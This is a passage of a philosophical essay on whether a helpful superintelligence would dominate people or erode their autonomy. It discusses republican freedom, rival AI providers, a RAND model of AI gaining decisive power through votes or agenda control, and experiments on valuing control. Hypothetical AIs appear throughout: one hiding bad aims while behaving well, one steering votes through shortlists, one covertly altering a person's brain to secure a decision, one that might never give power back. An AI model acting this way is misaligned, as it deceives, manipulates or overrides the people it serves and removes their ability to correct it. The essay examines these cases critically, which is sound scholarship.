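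But stopping help is not obviously interference. A woman who drives her neighbour to work every day and then stops has only ended a favour. Sparrow has in mind a much greater power, which an AI would have if it could destroy humanity whenever it wanted to. The power to stop helping becomes comparable when the help has driven out the alternatives. If the bus company closes because everyone in the street gets lifts from the woman, she can decide who keeps a job, and her passengers have good reason to flatter her. An AI that had replaced doctors, farms and courts could get its way in almost anything by threatening to stop.

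### A helper that would never stop

Suppose the AI would never withdraw its help or threaten to. Sparrow considers an AI that is certain never to act against humanity's wishes because it will never want to. He admits that this case strains republican intuitions, but still counts it as domination because the AI could harm people if it wanted to. On his view, people would be free only if the AI were *unable* to act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something with hardwired desires would be an agent. Fixing its motives would also fix its idea of what is good for people, which might come to differ from their own.

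Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, answers the point about agency by arguing that a decent person can't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, yet nobody concludes that she isn't an agent. The example also blurs the line between "would not" and "could not". If a settled character can make an act impossible for a person, a sufficiently settled character in an AI might be the limit that Sparrow asks for. People would still have to find out whether the AI's character was settled, and years of good behaviour would not prove it, since an AI biding its time would behave well too.

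In his main argument, Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this must be bad. He argues that Sparrow's reasons apply equally to God, who could also interfere and whom nobody could overthrow. So anyone who hopes that God exists has to reject some part of Sparrow's argument, and Luck suggests rejecting the claim that people should want complete freedom. He imagines that humanity grows decadent on technologies developed with the AI and sets out to destroy alien civilizations to protect its luxuries. An AI that could not act against human interests would have to let this happen, and Luck thinks it would be better to have one that could step in. He compares this to parents, who have to dominate their children to some extent to care for them. He accepts that adults are not children and is not confident that a real superintelligence would be the right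 kind of agent for the role.

The alien example is a good argument for a power to stop atrocities, but not for a power over whether a man gets treatment for his knee. Human institutions already separate these powers. For example, a court can take a child away from a violent parent without controlling what the parent eats.

In Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), the AI acts in everyone's best interests and becomes the conservator of the human race, like the guardian of an adult who can't manage their own affairs. Krook claims that no reward could make up for this loss of autonomy. He argues against defenders of American slavery, who described "happy slaves", that people deprived of their freedom can't be truly happy. Pettit's argument doesn't need this doubtful claim, because a master could still sell a slave who was truly happy.

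### Possible interference and binding rules

On the liberal view associated with Isaiah Berlin, freedom is the absence of interference, so a helper that could interfere but never does takes no freedom away. In *Freedom as independence*, List and Valentini (2016) defend a position between Berlin's and Pettit's. They agree with Pettit that the absence of constraints has to be robust, meaning that it must not depend on other people's goodwill. But they agree with liberals that freedom should not be "moralized", meaning that even a just constraint counts as a constraint. On this view, a guilty person in prison is unfree even if the sentence is just.

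It can be hard to tell what counts as a constraint. *Understanding freedom as independence* (2016), a blog post on the article, gives the example of an office manager who suggests that an employee wash the manager's car every weekend if he wants a promotion. The employee could say no, but it is unclear whether he washes the car freely. A powerful AI could use hints to constrain people in the same way.

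The three conceptions give different verdicts on two possible AIs.

| Case | Berlin's liberal view | Pettit | List and Valentini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI could interfere at will but never does | Free | Unfree | Unfree |
| The AI blocks weapons-making, under rules that people control | Less free | Not dominated | Less free |

Critics object that if possible interference makes people unfree, then nobody is free, because enough neighbours could always band together against anyone. Pettit's view that domination is a matter of degree helps answer this objection. The neighbours would first have to agree on a plan, whereas a superintelligence would not need anybody's agreement.

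A binding constitution, the second row of the table, would satisfy Pettit if people could contest the AI's decisions and win. Sparrow explains that a government leaves its citizens free when its power is "hostage to reason". It has to justify its actions in terms they accept, and if they are not convinced they can check its power, in the last resort by overthrowing it. He doubts that people could overthrow a superintelligence. Something outside the AI therefore has to be able to enforce the constitution, because otherwise people have only the AI's promise to follow it. The obvious candidates are other AIs and human control of the machines it runs on.

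### Rival providers and the right to leave

Several providers are better than one if they are independent. Suppose each has a 1% chance of cutting a person off in a given year. With three independent providers, the chance that all three do so that year is 0.01³, or one in a million. If all three run copies of the same model, they will probably make the same decision, and the chance stays close to 1%. Having competing providers also reduces domination, because no single provider decides whether the person gets help, and each has a reason to treat its customers well.

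But the rivalry may not last. According to *Human empowerment in an AI society*, competition can itself disempower people by concentrating power among the winners or by trapping everyone in a bad equilibrium. A commenter on *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* expects that if everyone had a personal AI, the teams that pulled ahead would be those that started out powerful and acted recklessly. The commenter concludes that a government, or a single well-meaning AI or coalition, would have to ban this unrestricted competition, which would leave people relying on a single provider again.

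Rival providers also don't help the user if each serves its owner. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz worried that someone could use personal AI advisers to manipulate people where power is unequal. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replied that his own proposed design for such advisers should rule out interference by third parties, if companies honour it. Users then need a way to make companies do so, much as citizens need a way to enforce a constitution.

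A right of exit faces a similar problem. Another commenter on *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that people are disempowered largely because they cannot leave an economy or society that disempowers them. Fusion, nanotechnology and biotechnology might make leaving possible by letting people survive on their own in space. But a superintelligence might keep them under surveillance. In the discussion of Pearson's post, his critic was happy for people to leave with a supercomputer as long as they did not build a rival AI that could take over the world. Pearson thought that people under surveillance had not really left. He also asked what would happen if the chance of their building such an AI were only 0.0000001%. Even then, someone who cared only about the number of future lives at stake might forbid them to go.

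Being able to leave also protects people better against a bad provider than against one that abandons them. The girl can walk out of her father's workshop, but then she will not have a bridge. To protect herself in case he changes his mind, she needs another workshop or the ability to build a bridge herself.

### Power grids and hospitals

People already depend on power grids, markets and hospitals, and few would say that this has taken away their autonomy. On Pearson's definition, almost nothing they do with electricity is autonomous, so he seems to be measuring something other than autonomy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the more plausible view that people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action or understanding every part of an infrastructure. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose effective influence and have no realistic means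 of restoring it. The paper therefore separates how much influence people have at a given time from the probability that they will lose it for good. With a generous AI, people might have a lot of influence today and still be likely to lose it permanently.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that all reliance on others destroys autonomy. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence, which might lack the features that make present suppliers dependable. A power company needs its customers' money, its engineers live on the same grid, a regulator can fine it, and an unhappy customer can buy a generator. The company is dependable partly because it needs its customers, whereas Pearson's critic thought it an advantage that a good AI would look after people without needing them economically.

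### From one person to a society

A customer can buy a generator by herself, but fining the power company takes a collective decision. Whether a provider dominates her therefore depends partly on whether people can still act together to make decisions that bind it. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to model how AI could weaken this collective ability.

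In that theory, a coalition is decisive for a choice if, whenever all its members agree, the group's decision follows their preference, whatever everyone else wants. This property of groups is different from Barry's decisiveness. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

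In a committee of five people that votes by majority, any three members can decide a vote, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI could change such a body. In one, "human disenfranchisement", people lose their decision-making roles. If automation removes two of the five seats, any two of the remaining three people can decide. In another, "AI enfranchisement", AIs gain decision-making power. If AIs take two of the five seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions, but only one is entirely human. If AIs take a third seat, they can outvote the people.

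The remaining way is agenda control, in which the AI has no vote but influences which options the voters see. Suppose three people are choosing a site for a hospital. One ranks the sites north, east, south. Another ranks them east, south, north, and the last ranks them south, north, east. By two votes to one, north beats east, east beats south, and south beats north. An AI that draws up a shortlist of two can therefore secure any site by leaving out the one that would beat it. People still cast every vote, so a count of seats would show no change. A better voting rule would not remove every weakness of this sort, because the classical theorems covered in the textbook chapter *Aggregation* show that no method of combining people's preferences is perfect.

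In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could consist of AIs, but it could also be a human dictator or a committee of five people who must all agree, since no smaller part of the committee is decisive. Whether the end state is alarming therefore depends on who is in the coalition.

The mathematics alone does not make the end state permanent either. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls the end state hypothetical and gives three reasons why people might not recover from it. The AIs would have to choose to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AIs from so many institutions would be costly and complex. These are empirical claims that someone would have to check. The model does not establish how likely the end state is or when it might arrive.

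It also assumes that listing the human and AI members of coalitions is enough to describe decisions, which leaves out whose wishes each AI serves. If an AI delegate replaced a person and always voted as that person wanted, the coalition would have one fewer human member, but the person's influence would be unchanged. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose their influence bit by bit. In a related objection, a commenter doubts that this would happen if AIs reliably did what their designers intended at little extra cost, and worries more about people using AI to seize power.

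Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as democratic government and critical infrastructure. A rule that every such coalition must include a human would stop the AIs on the committee from outvoting the people, but it would do nothing about the hospital shortlist. Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. But a falling override rate is ambiguous, because people also override an AI less often when its advice improves.

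The model covers collective agency and doesn't measure how far one person governs her own life. An AI might respect all of a woman's choices about her work, home and health in a society where people could no longer decide anything about the AI. Her outcomes would depend on her choices, but she would have no protection if the AI changed its mind. Moon and Boudreaux's recommendation to test whether organisations could restore human decision-making is therefore relevant to her too. To pass such a test, an organisation would need people who still had the expertise to take over.

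## Gifts and earned goods

An organisation whose staff can still do the work is protected if its AI stops, but many people would want to do some things themselves even if the AI were certain never to stop. A woman who has spent three years writing a novel would probably not swap it for an identical one that an AI had left on her desk the first morning, although that would have saved her three years. Why might the one she wrote be worth more to her if the two books match word for word?

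A novelist might give any of four reasons for being glad she wrote her novel herself: writing it was an achievement, she deserves the praise it gets, she learned to write, or she simply wants the book to exist because of her. An AI can take away one of these reasons and leave the others.

### Achievement

The philosopher Gwen Bradford gave the most detailed account of the first reason in her book *Achievement* (2015). On her view, an achievement consists of a difficult process and the product it competently causes. Competence here means, roughly, that the person knows what she is doing. *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017), an explanation of Bradford's view, uses a lottery to show why competence is needed. Buying the ticket led to the win, and winning was extremely hard to bring about, but the winner exercised no skill.

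Bradford defines difficulty as effort, so the same task can be difficult for one person and easy for another. A piece that most violinists can't play may take a virtuoso hardly any effort. Her performance is then an achievement by the standards of violinists in general, but not by her own.

According to a review of Bradford's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bradford thinks achievements are valuable because they exercise two central human capacities together. Effort exercises the will, and competence exercises the ability to respond to reasons. Exercising both together is worth more than exercising each separately, so a person could not get the same value by doing something exhausting but mindless and then something clever but easy. The reviewer compares writing a dissertation with taking a magic pill that gives the same knowledge and everything else except the achievement.

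The reviewer also makes the good objection that some poets seem to write brilliant short poems in bursts of inspiration, without much practice or effort. Bradford could reply that most writers would need enormous effort to produce such poems. But if the value comes from exercising the will, it is hard to see how other people's effort could supply it. Anyone who thinks these poems are achievements should not dismiss a novel written with an AI merely because it came easily.

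### A novel written with an AI

Suppose the woman types "write me a novel about a lighthouse" and receives a good one. The novel exists only because she asked for it, like the bridge that a girl gets from her father by saying "yes, please". By Bradford's standard the woman has achieved nothing, because asking was easy and she had no idea how to bring about the book she got.

Suppose instead that she writes every chapter herself, the AI points out where the story drags, and she rewrites those chapters. This is clearly an achievement, and the criticism may make it a greater one by giving her harder problems to solve.

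The cases in between depend on what counts as the product. If she works out the plot over a year and the AI writes the sentences, she has achieved a plot. If she reads 400 drafts and picks the best, she has put in a lot of effort, but that effort is competent only if she can tell a good draft from a bad one. If she can, she has achieved a good selection, as the editor of an anthology does. Similarly, the boy whose mother reglued his bridge competently caused a bridge that would hold six kilograms, but the bridge that held ten was partly his mother's.

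Now suppose the woman writes every word, but the AI would have finished the novel to the same standard if she had given up. Her book is still an achievement, because Bradford's conditions concern how it came about, not what would have happened otherwise.

### The achievement gap

In 2021 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued that automation threatens to create "achievement gaps" at work, where people can no longer achieve what they once could. They judge an achievement by the value of what the person produces, how far the result came from her actions rather than luck, what she gave up for it, and whether she acted voluntarily. Automation can weaken the first three even when people keep their jobs. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm may be exhausted by evening, but he has done none of the planning. A novelist who writes scenes to an AI's outline may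 make far fewer decisions than before, even if she types as much.

*Workplace automation without achievement gaps* replies that the claim rests on several conceptual ambiguities, although it accepts wider reasons to worry about automation. Scripter, in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, separates a weak version of the claim, that automation may open some gaps, from a strong one, that it may leave people with fewer possible achievements on balance. The weak version is easy to accept, because a machine that takes over a whole job removes whatever the worker used to achieve in it. Testing the strong version also requires counting the achievements that automation makes possible, such as a film made by one person who could never have paid a crew.

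It can also be hard to tell whether someone has lost an achievement or something else. Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion of the board game Go, retired in 2019, three years after the program AlphaGo beat him 4–1. He said that even if he became number one, he would not be at the top. But beating another professional still took as much skill and effort as before, so by Bradford's standard his wins would still have been achievements. He had lost the chance to be the best player there was, which is a real loss, but one that every other professional already lived with.

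### Desert, learning and making the difference

Desert concerns what it is fitting for a person to receive, given what she has done. It matters most when people compete. If a boy wins a ribbon for a model bridge because his mother helped him, and it should have gone to a girl who built hers without help, his mother has wronged the girl, however hard he worked. Adding to someone's income wrongs nobody in this way if nobody else goes without. A person can also deserve something without a notable achievement, as a cleaner deserves her wages for an ordinary week. So if an AI gives people goods they are not competing for, "they did not earn them" is a weak objection.

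People keep what they learn even after the result is gone. The boy would still know more about joints than he did two weeks ago if the bridge had fallen into a river. This is a good reason for a helper to leave some work to the person, but it doesn't show that earned results are better in themselves. He could have learned the same things from a practice bridge that nobody entered in a competition. And if an AI could give him the skill directly, learning would no longer be a reason to make him work for the result.

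People can want to have made the difference themselves even when the task is easy, earns no merit and teaches them nothing. A couple may want to name their own baby and resent a grandmother who does it first, even if she picks the name they had in mind. Nozick's result machine, which produces whatever its user would have produced, does not satisfy this wish, however accurate it is. Of the four reasons, this is the one that counterfactual dependence describes best.

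### Gifts that leave effort its effect

A gift does not necessarily reduce how much an outcome depends on the person who receives it. Suppose a woman wants to run a bakery but cannot afford the lease, so she cannot open one however hard she works. A helper could give her a trust fund that pays the same amount whatever she does. It could add a tool, such as a program that forecasts bread sales, or lessons in forecasting them herself. Or it could guarantee the bakery's survival by stepping in whenever the business was about to fail. The table gives invented figures for the chance that the bakery is still open after five years.

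| Help | If she works at it | If she doesn't | Difference her work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Trust fund | 60% | 0% | 60 points |
| Trust fund and tool | 80% | 0% | 80 points |
| Trust fund and lessons | 80% | 0% | 80 points |
| Guarantee | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The trust fund lets her work have an effect it could not have had before. It resembles the flat-gift AI, except that it also opens a new option. The guarantee resembles the top-up AI. The trust fund might weaken her motivation, but her work would still make the difference if she did it.

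The tool and the lessons score the same in the table, but they differ if the helper leaves. Without the program, her chance falls back to 60%, while she keeps what the lessons taught her. The lessons also give her more to achieve, because she now does the forecasting. But she may have no interest in forecasting and want to spend the time on bread. A tool that takes over a dull part of a project can leave more effort for the part the person cares about.

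If an AI guarantees that a woman's bakery will stay open, she has the best chance of having a bakery, but her work no longer affects whether it stays open. The AI could instead promise only that she will keep her home if the bakery closes. That protects her from the worst result and still lets her work affect whether the bakery survives.

### What people pay to rely on themselves

Economists have tried to measure how much people want results to depend on them. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let participants bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. If participants had cared only about expected money, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, given their own beliefs about who would be right. They did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of the expected earnings from the bets to keep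 control.

A 2012 working paper by Owens and colleagues describes an experiment with 108 participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware. In the three main conditions, each participant saw ten of her own questions and ten of her partner's, for 15 seconds each, and estimated the chance that each would be answered correctly. She then chose ten times between receiving $20 if she got a particular question right and receiving $20 if her partner got one right. Collecting the estimates first made it possible to distinguish the wish for control from overconfidence. If a participant gave herself a 50% chance and her partner 60%, betting on herself cost her $2 in expected winnings by her own estimate.

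The gap was smaller in these conditions, where participants saw their estimates as they chose. They bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, compared with the 56.3% that their beliefs would justify. When the two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, the figures were 65.8% and 53.8%. A separate group of 22 people, who made no estimates and chose with the questions in front of them, bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, as the published article also reports. People may therefore indulge a wish for control more freely when they can't see what they give up for it.

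Participants also varied widely around this average. By the stricter of two calculations of the premium, 18 of the 69 participants with consistent choices would pay for control and 6 would pay to avoid it. The other 45 showed no premium either way. Some participants might have bet on themselves because they knew less about their partners. Giving participants more information about their partners did not reduce the average individual premium, but the gap across all choices almost disappeared in the best-informed condition, so this explanation remains possible.

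In every case the participant chose the bet. She paid to make the money depend on her own performance, which is close to simply wanting to have made the difference. Answering a question may also be more fun with $20 at stake. Either way, the experiment does not show that the $20 did her more good when she had earned it.

### What people pay to keep a decision

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measure how much people value the right to decide. Their 2013 working paper describes a game in which a "principal" can run a project or hand it over to an "agent". Whoever runs the project picks one of two versions and pays for the effort put into it, and that effort determines the chance of success. The principal states the minimum effort the agent must make for her to hand over the project.

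In one of the ten games, a principal who cared only about her expected points would choose an effort of 60 if she kept control. This gives a 60% chance of success and, after costs, an expected 136 points. She would also expect 136 points if the agent chose an effort of 40 and his preferred version, so she should demand at least 40 before handing over control. If she demands 60 instead, she is treating a handover worth 154 points as no better than keeping control for 136, which suggests that she values the right to decide at 18 points.

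Real principals might have other reasons for this demand, such as a dislike of risk. The researchers therefore showed them the same gambles later, without mentioning the project or the agent, and asked for the lowest sure payment they would accept in place of each. If principals placed no value on the right to decide itself, they should have priced the gambles from handing over control and from keeping it equally. On average, the 69 principals priced the gambles from handing over control 16.7% higher, and 83% of them put a positive value on the right to decide.

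That value roughly doubled when the stakes doubled. It was also higher when the principal's and agent's interests were more closely aligned, which suggests that people would still be reluctant to hand over a decision to an AI that shared their aims. But the agents were other participants with no special ability, and the principals might have felt differently about a helper that was far better at the task.

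The experiment also could not show whether the result arose because people like deciding or because they dislike being subject to someone else's decision. Such a dislike is closer to Pettit's worry about domination than to a wish to earn what one gets. Someone who felt only that dislike might be content to leave the decision to a coin toss.

Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023), in *The intrinsic value of decision rights*, repeated the experiment and closely reproduced the result for individuals. In their 2020 working paper, with 210 participants, they report no significant difference from the original. They also had pairs act as the principal and discuss each choice by online chat. Pairs that worked together smoothly valued the right to decide much less, often at an amount the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Pairs that quarrelled or barely communicated valued it about twice as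 highly as individuals did. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that how much people value the right to decide depends partly on how well the process of deciding goes.

Even a very small say may satisfy some people. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), whose participants were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did unless they could slightly influence the prediction. A company could satisfy that wish with a slider that changes almost nothing. Moving the slider would not be an achievement on Bradford's account, so a person can be content with her part in a result without having done much.

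A control premium is evidence that people want control, which is a reason to let them have it. It does not prove that an earned life is better, because people also pay for things that do them no good, such as cigarettes. The results from the 45 participants who showed no premium do not prove that earning has no value either, since those participants may have cared about it in their careers but not in a quiz.

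### Animals that work for free food

None of these experiments gave people the same good either free or in return for work, but experiments on animals come closer. Many animals will work for food when identical food is freely available beside them, which psychologists call contrafreeloading. Glen Jensen reported it in rats in 1963, and researchers have since found it in pigeons, parrots and several other species. Domestic cats are the best-known exception, and mostly eat from an open tray when they can choose between it and a food puzzle. Other species tend to work less for their food when they are very hungry or the work gets harder.

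*Free to Optimize* mentions a similar claim that, all else being equal, organisms will choose to reward themselves rather than be rewarded by a caretaker. Yudkowsky found the claim interesting but suspected that the commentary he took it from had cited the wrong principle, and he left open whether the result was real.

Animals sometimes work for food they could get for free, a behavior called contrafreeloading, but this is weak evidence that earned goods are worth more. An animal that keeps pressing a lever learns whether it still works, which would be useful if the free food ran out. It may also press the lever because it is bored in a bare cage. Both explanations fit the finding that hungry animals do this less, since they need food more urgently than information or entertainment. Neither explanation requires the animal to care that it produced the food, and a cat's behavior at an open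 tray is no evidence about whether a novelist should write her own book.

### Difficulty kept on purpose

A superintelligence could write the woman's novel in a second. If it holds back so that she can spend three years writing it herself, her struggle is optional in a way that earlier novelists' struggles were not, and someone might say she is only playing a game.

The philosopher Bernard Suits would accept the description but wouldn't consider it an insult. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined a game as an attempt to reach a goal under rules that forbid the most efficient means, which players accept because the rules make the activity possible. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but doesn't carry it there by hand. Suits imagined a utopia in which people could have anything they needed without work, and argued that they would fill their lives with games. One of his utopians builds houses,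 although he could have a finished house at once.

Mountaineers already choose difficulty they could avoid, since there is often an easier way up. Standing on a summit has little value apart from having climbed to it, and a cable car on the other side of the mountain does not spoil the climb. On Bradford's account, this is because the climb is still difficult and the climber still needs to know what she is doing. So artificial difficulty does not undermine achievements whose point is mainly in the doing, which can include a novel someone writes for the sake of writing it.

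Suits himself was uneasy about this answer. His Grasshopper fears that people who learned that all their activities were games would decide their lives were not worth living. They may want other people to need what they do, which a game cannot give them.

Rescue shows the difficulty best. Suppose a lifeguard sees a child in trouble and stays in her chair so that a boy on the beach can be a hero. If she would dive in as soon as he faltered, the child did not need him. The child needed him only if she was willing to let the child drown, which would be terrible. An AI that left dangers in place to give people a purpose would likewise either make their help unnecessary or put someone at risk to make it necessary. Scientific discovery raises a milder version of the problem, since a mathematician who wants to be first to prove a theorem may not be satisfied if the AI has only agreed not to look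 for a proof.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a world where machines do every practical task better than people, and looks for purposes that would remain. Some might remain because they require a particular person to act, such as honouring the dead or carrying on a tradition. Suppose a man asks his daughter to sing at his funeral. An AI could produce a better performance in her voice, but it would not be what he asked for. She is needed because her father wanted the song to come from her, not because someone left an obstacle in her way to make her feel useful, and she would still be needed if she found singing easy.

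This is a better answer than Suits's for people who want to be needed, but it covers only part of what they may want. Such purposes come mostly from families, friends and communities, and matter mostly within those groups. They would give little comfort to a person who wants to be important to the world at large, by ending a famine or proving a theorem that no machine could prove.

### When it should not matter who did it

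For some results, nobody should care who achieves them. Yudkowsky's example is a cure for cancer. Suppose a disease kills a thousand people a day, and an AI has found the cure but waits a month so that a human team can find it first. The team gains an achievement, but 30,000 people die during the delay. A patient would not trade a day of her life for a human to get credit for the discovery, and a researcher should not ask her to, because the research was worth doing to save patients like her.

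The researcher may still feel a loss when the AI publishes the cure, and she need not be ashamed of it, because she wanted to solve the problem as well as help the patients. The patients now have what they needed, and she can still set the paper aside and try to work out the answer herself.

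## Does dependence on one's own choices amount to autonomy?

A researcher who sets aside a published cure and works on the problem for her own satisfaction is governing her own life, although nothing she does now affects whether the patients recover. If autonomy were the same thing as counterfactual dependence, people would govern themselves exactly to the extent that outcomes would change if they decided differently. Her case gives some reason to doubt this, although it is an easy case because much else still depends on her choices.

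### An AI that never had to step in

People often excuse themselves by saying they had no choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) states the principle behind such excuses, which is that a person is morally responsible for an act only if she could have done something else.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility*, attacked this principle with a story that philosophers still debate. As *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* (2009) retells it, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and will go to considerable lengths to make him do it, but would rather not reveal his involvement. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and will interfere only if Jones is clearly going to decide to do something else. Jones decides, for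 his own reasons, to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet it seems wrong to excuse him for that reason, because Black played no part in what he did. The philosopher John Martin Fischer (2012) traces the idea to John Locke's example of a man who willingly stays in a room without knowing that it is locked.

A superintelligence could play Black's part very well. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to quit her job to look after her father, and an AI that can read her brain has concluded that she should. If it saw that she was about to decide to keep the job, it would alter a few signals in her brain so that she decided to quit. She thinks about it for a month, talks to her father and decides to quit, so the AI does nothing.

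This guarantee is stronger than the one the mother gave her son's bridge, because the AI guarantees the decision itself. But the woman's own reasons explain every step that led to her decision. If she decided autonomously, a decision can be autonomous even when the result doesn't depend on it.

### Do the replies to Frankfurt apply to autonomy?

The best-known reply is that Black needs a warning sign. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains that some hesitation or brain state must show that Jones is about to decide the other way. It was up to Jones whether he produced that sign, so he had an alternative, a "flicker of freedom". In popular versions of this reply, Jones is responsible for deciding on his own, and he could have avoided doing so. Frankfurt's defenders answer that such an alternative is too slight to explain why anyone is responsible.

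Applied to autonomy, the reply shows that whether the woman left her job by her own decision or through the AI's interference did depend on her. That may matter to her. But any guaranteed result depends on the person in this way if its description includes how it came about, just as being "rich through work" always depends on working. And her only alternative was to let the AI alter her brain, which is not a valuable option.

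Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet replied in another way, by asking how reliable the sign is. If it settles what Jones will decide, the story assumes determinism, and people who think that determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that Jones is responsible. If it does not, Jones could still have made a decision Black did not expect. Fischer had already argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that even people who think determinism rules out responsibility can accept Frankfurt's view that responsibility need not require control.

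This dispute matters more for whether anyone can be responsible with no alternatives at all than for autonomy, which comes in degrees. Suppose the AI would notice 99% of the time if the woman were about to keep her job. By Barry's formula, her decisiveness over leaving is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, compared with 1 if there were no AI. She has an alternative, as the reply requires, but 99% of the dependence is gone. If dependence measured autonomy, the AI would have taken away almost all her autonomy in this decision without doing anything. That is hard to believe, even given the objection about reliable signs.

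*Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* rejects Frankfurt's argument for a different reason. The paper is by a compatibilist, someone who thinks free choice can exist in a deterministic world, but it holds that Frankfurt's stories should not change the mind of anyone who starts with the common-sense principle. Some compatibilists say that Jones never lost the ability to decide otherwise, because Black would take it away only by acting. Similarly, a glass is still fragile if a sorcerer stands ready to harden it as soon as it falls. This applies easily to autonomy, since the woman could still think and choose as well as before. But an ability that the AI would cancel the moment she used it does not make the result depend on her. The reply therefore connects autonomy with competence, but leaves the connection between autonomy and dependence in doubt.

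Even if Frankfurt is right about responsibility, autonomy may require more. Holding someone responsible means asking whether a past act came from her. Autonomy also includes having the final say, and the AI had a veto over this woman's decision. She would have good reason to be angry if she found out, but much of her anger would probably be about the AI's power over her. Suppose the door of Locke's room has rusted shut. The man inside cannot leave, but nobody has power over him, and if he wanted to stay all evening he has lost very little. So domination seems to explain more of what is wrong with the AI's plan than the fact that the outcome didn't depend on her choice.

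The story is also harder to extend to a whole life. If an AI with a plan for the woman was ready to intervene in thousands of decisions and never needed to, this could hardly be luck. The AI might have shaped her to fit the plan, or based the plan on a forecast of what she would want. If it used a forecast, different wishes would have led to a different plan, so her life did depend on her.

### Handing over decisions, and binding oneself

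People often choose to make outcomes depend less on their own decisions. Suppose the man with the damaged knee tells his AI to book his medical appointments, pay his bills and choose his insurance. None of this now depends on what he decides from day to day, and he has more time for joinery. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, point out that relying on technology often reduces a person's autonomy in one task while increasing it in the pursuit of higher-level goals. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may have lost nothing important if she writes better code with an assistant. Buijsman and his colleagues worry much more about people losing control of their decisions and values than about this kind of loss.

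The man's instruction is compatible with his autonomy because he chose to give it, knows roughly what it covers and can withdraw it. The results still depend on him, but through one general decision instead of many small ones. He might also have reached the same arrangement without deciding on it. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, expect assistants increasingly to anticipate what people would do and act before they do, for instance by picking a dish at a new restaurant. A man who accepts such suggestions for years may have handed over as much as the man with the standing instruction. But he drifted into it, and Enoch contrasts drifting into a career or relationship with being its author.

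People can also stop themselves from making a later choice. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Enoch's dieter could similarly ask his son in the morning to take away his dessert later, whereas in Enoch's example the son took it uninvited and so offended against his autonomy.

| | He reaches for the dessert | He leaves it alone |
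|---|---|---|
| He asked his son to remove it | No dessert | No dessert |
| He did not ask | Dessert | No dessert |

Once he had asked that morning, nothing he did at dinner made a difference, which is what he wanted. He still had the final say, but he exercised it when he made the request. If he was going to reach for the dessert, the result depended on that request.

Suppose a father has asked his son to keep him from eating dessert, but at dinner he says it is his birthday and he has changed his mind. His two decisions now conflict. The son could make the outcome depend on either one, so he can't use dependence to choose between them. He needs to know which decision better reflects his father's values and whether his father was thinking clearly when he made it. Ulysses was under the Sirens' enchantment when he asked to be untied, but the father's birthday may be a good reason to eat dessert.

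### Trivial choices, and choices about survival

Raz's man in the pit has dependence without autonomy. He is stuck there for life, with enough food and no great discomfort. Whether he eats now or a little later, and whether he scratches his left ear, depends entirely on him. By some measures, this gives him a lot of control. If he can scratch or not in each of sixteen waking hours, he can choose among 65,536 different days, which is 16 bits of empowerment. The woman who could work or idle under the flat-gift AI had only 1 bit of empowerment over her bank balance, but nobody would conclude that the man governs his life better than she does.

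Raz's example of the hounded woman is a problem even for a version of the measure that counts only important results. She shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly, and she needs all her strength and ingenuity to escape it. Few results matter more than her survival, which depends on nearly everything she does. Yet she never has a chance to think about anything else, and Raz denies that she is autonomous.

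Her case shows the danger of helpers that try to maximise how much depends on a person's own choices. An AI could raise a man's decisiveness over whether he eats tonight from 0 to 1 by cancelling a meal he was otherwise sure to get. More would then depend on him, but he would have less time and thought for everything else in his life.

An outcome can also depend heavily on a person's choice without her knowing it. Suppose a woman takes either a red or a blue cup from the shelf each morning, and an AI secretly uses one morning's choice to decide which of two towns gets a hospital. The hospital's location depends entirely on her choice, but she is not steering it in the sense of *Free to Optimize*, because she does not know that her choice affects it. Something similar happens without any AI. Leaving the house a minute late may change whom a stranger meets and marries, but nobody would call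 that governing one's life. Dependence contributes to self-government only when the person has some understanding of what her choice will do.

### Preferences that an AI has shaped

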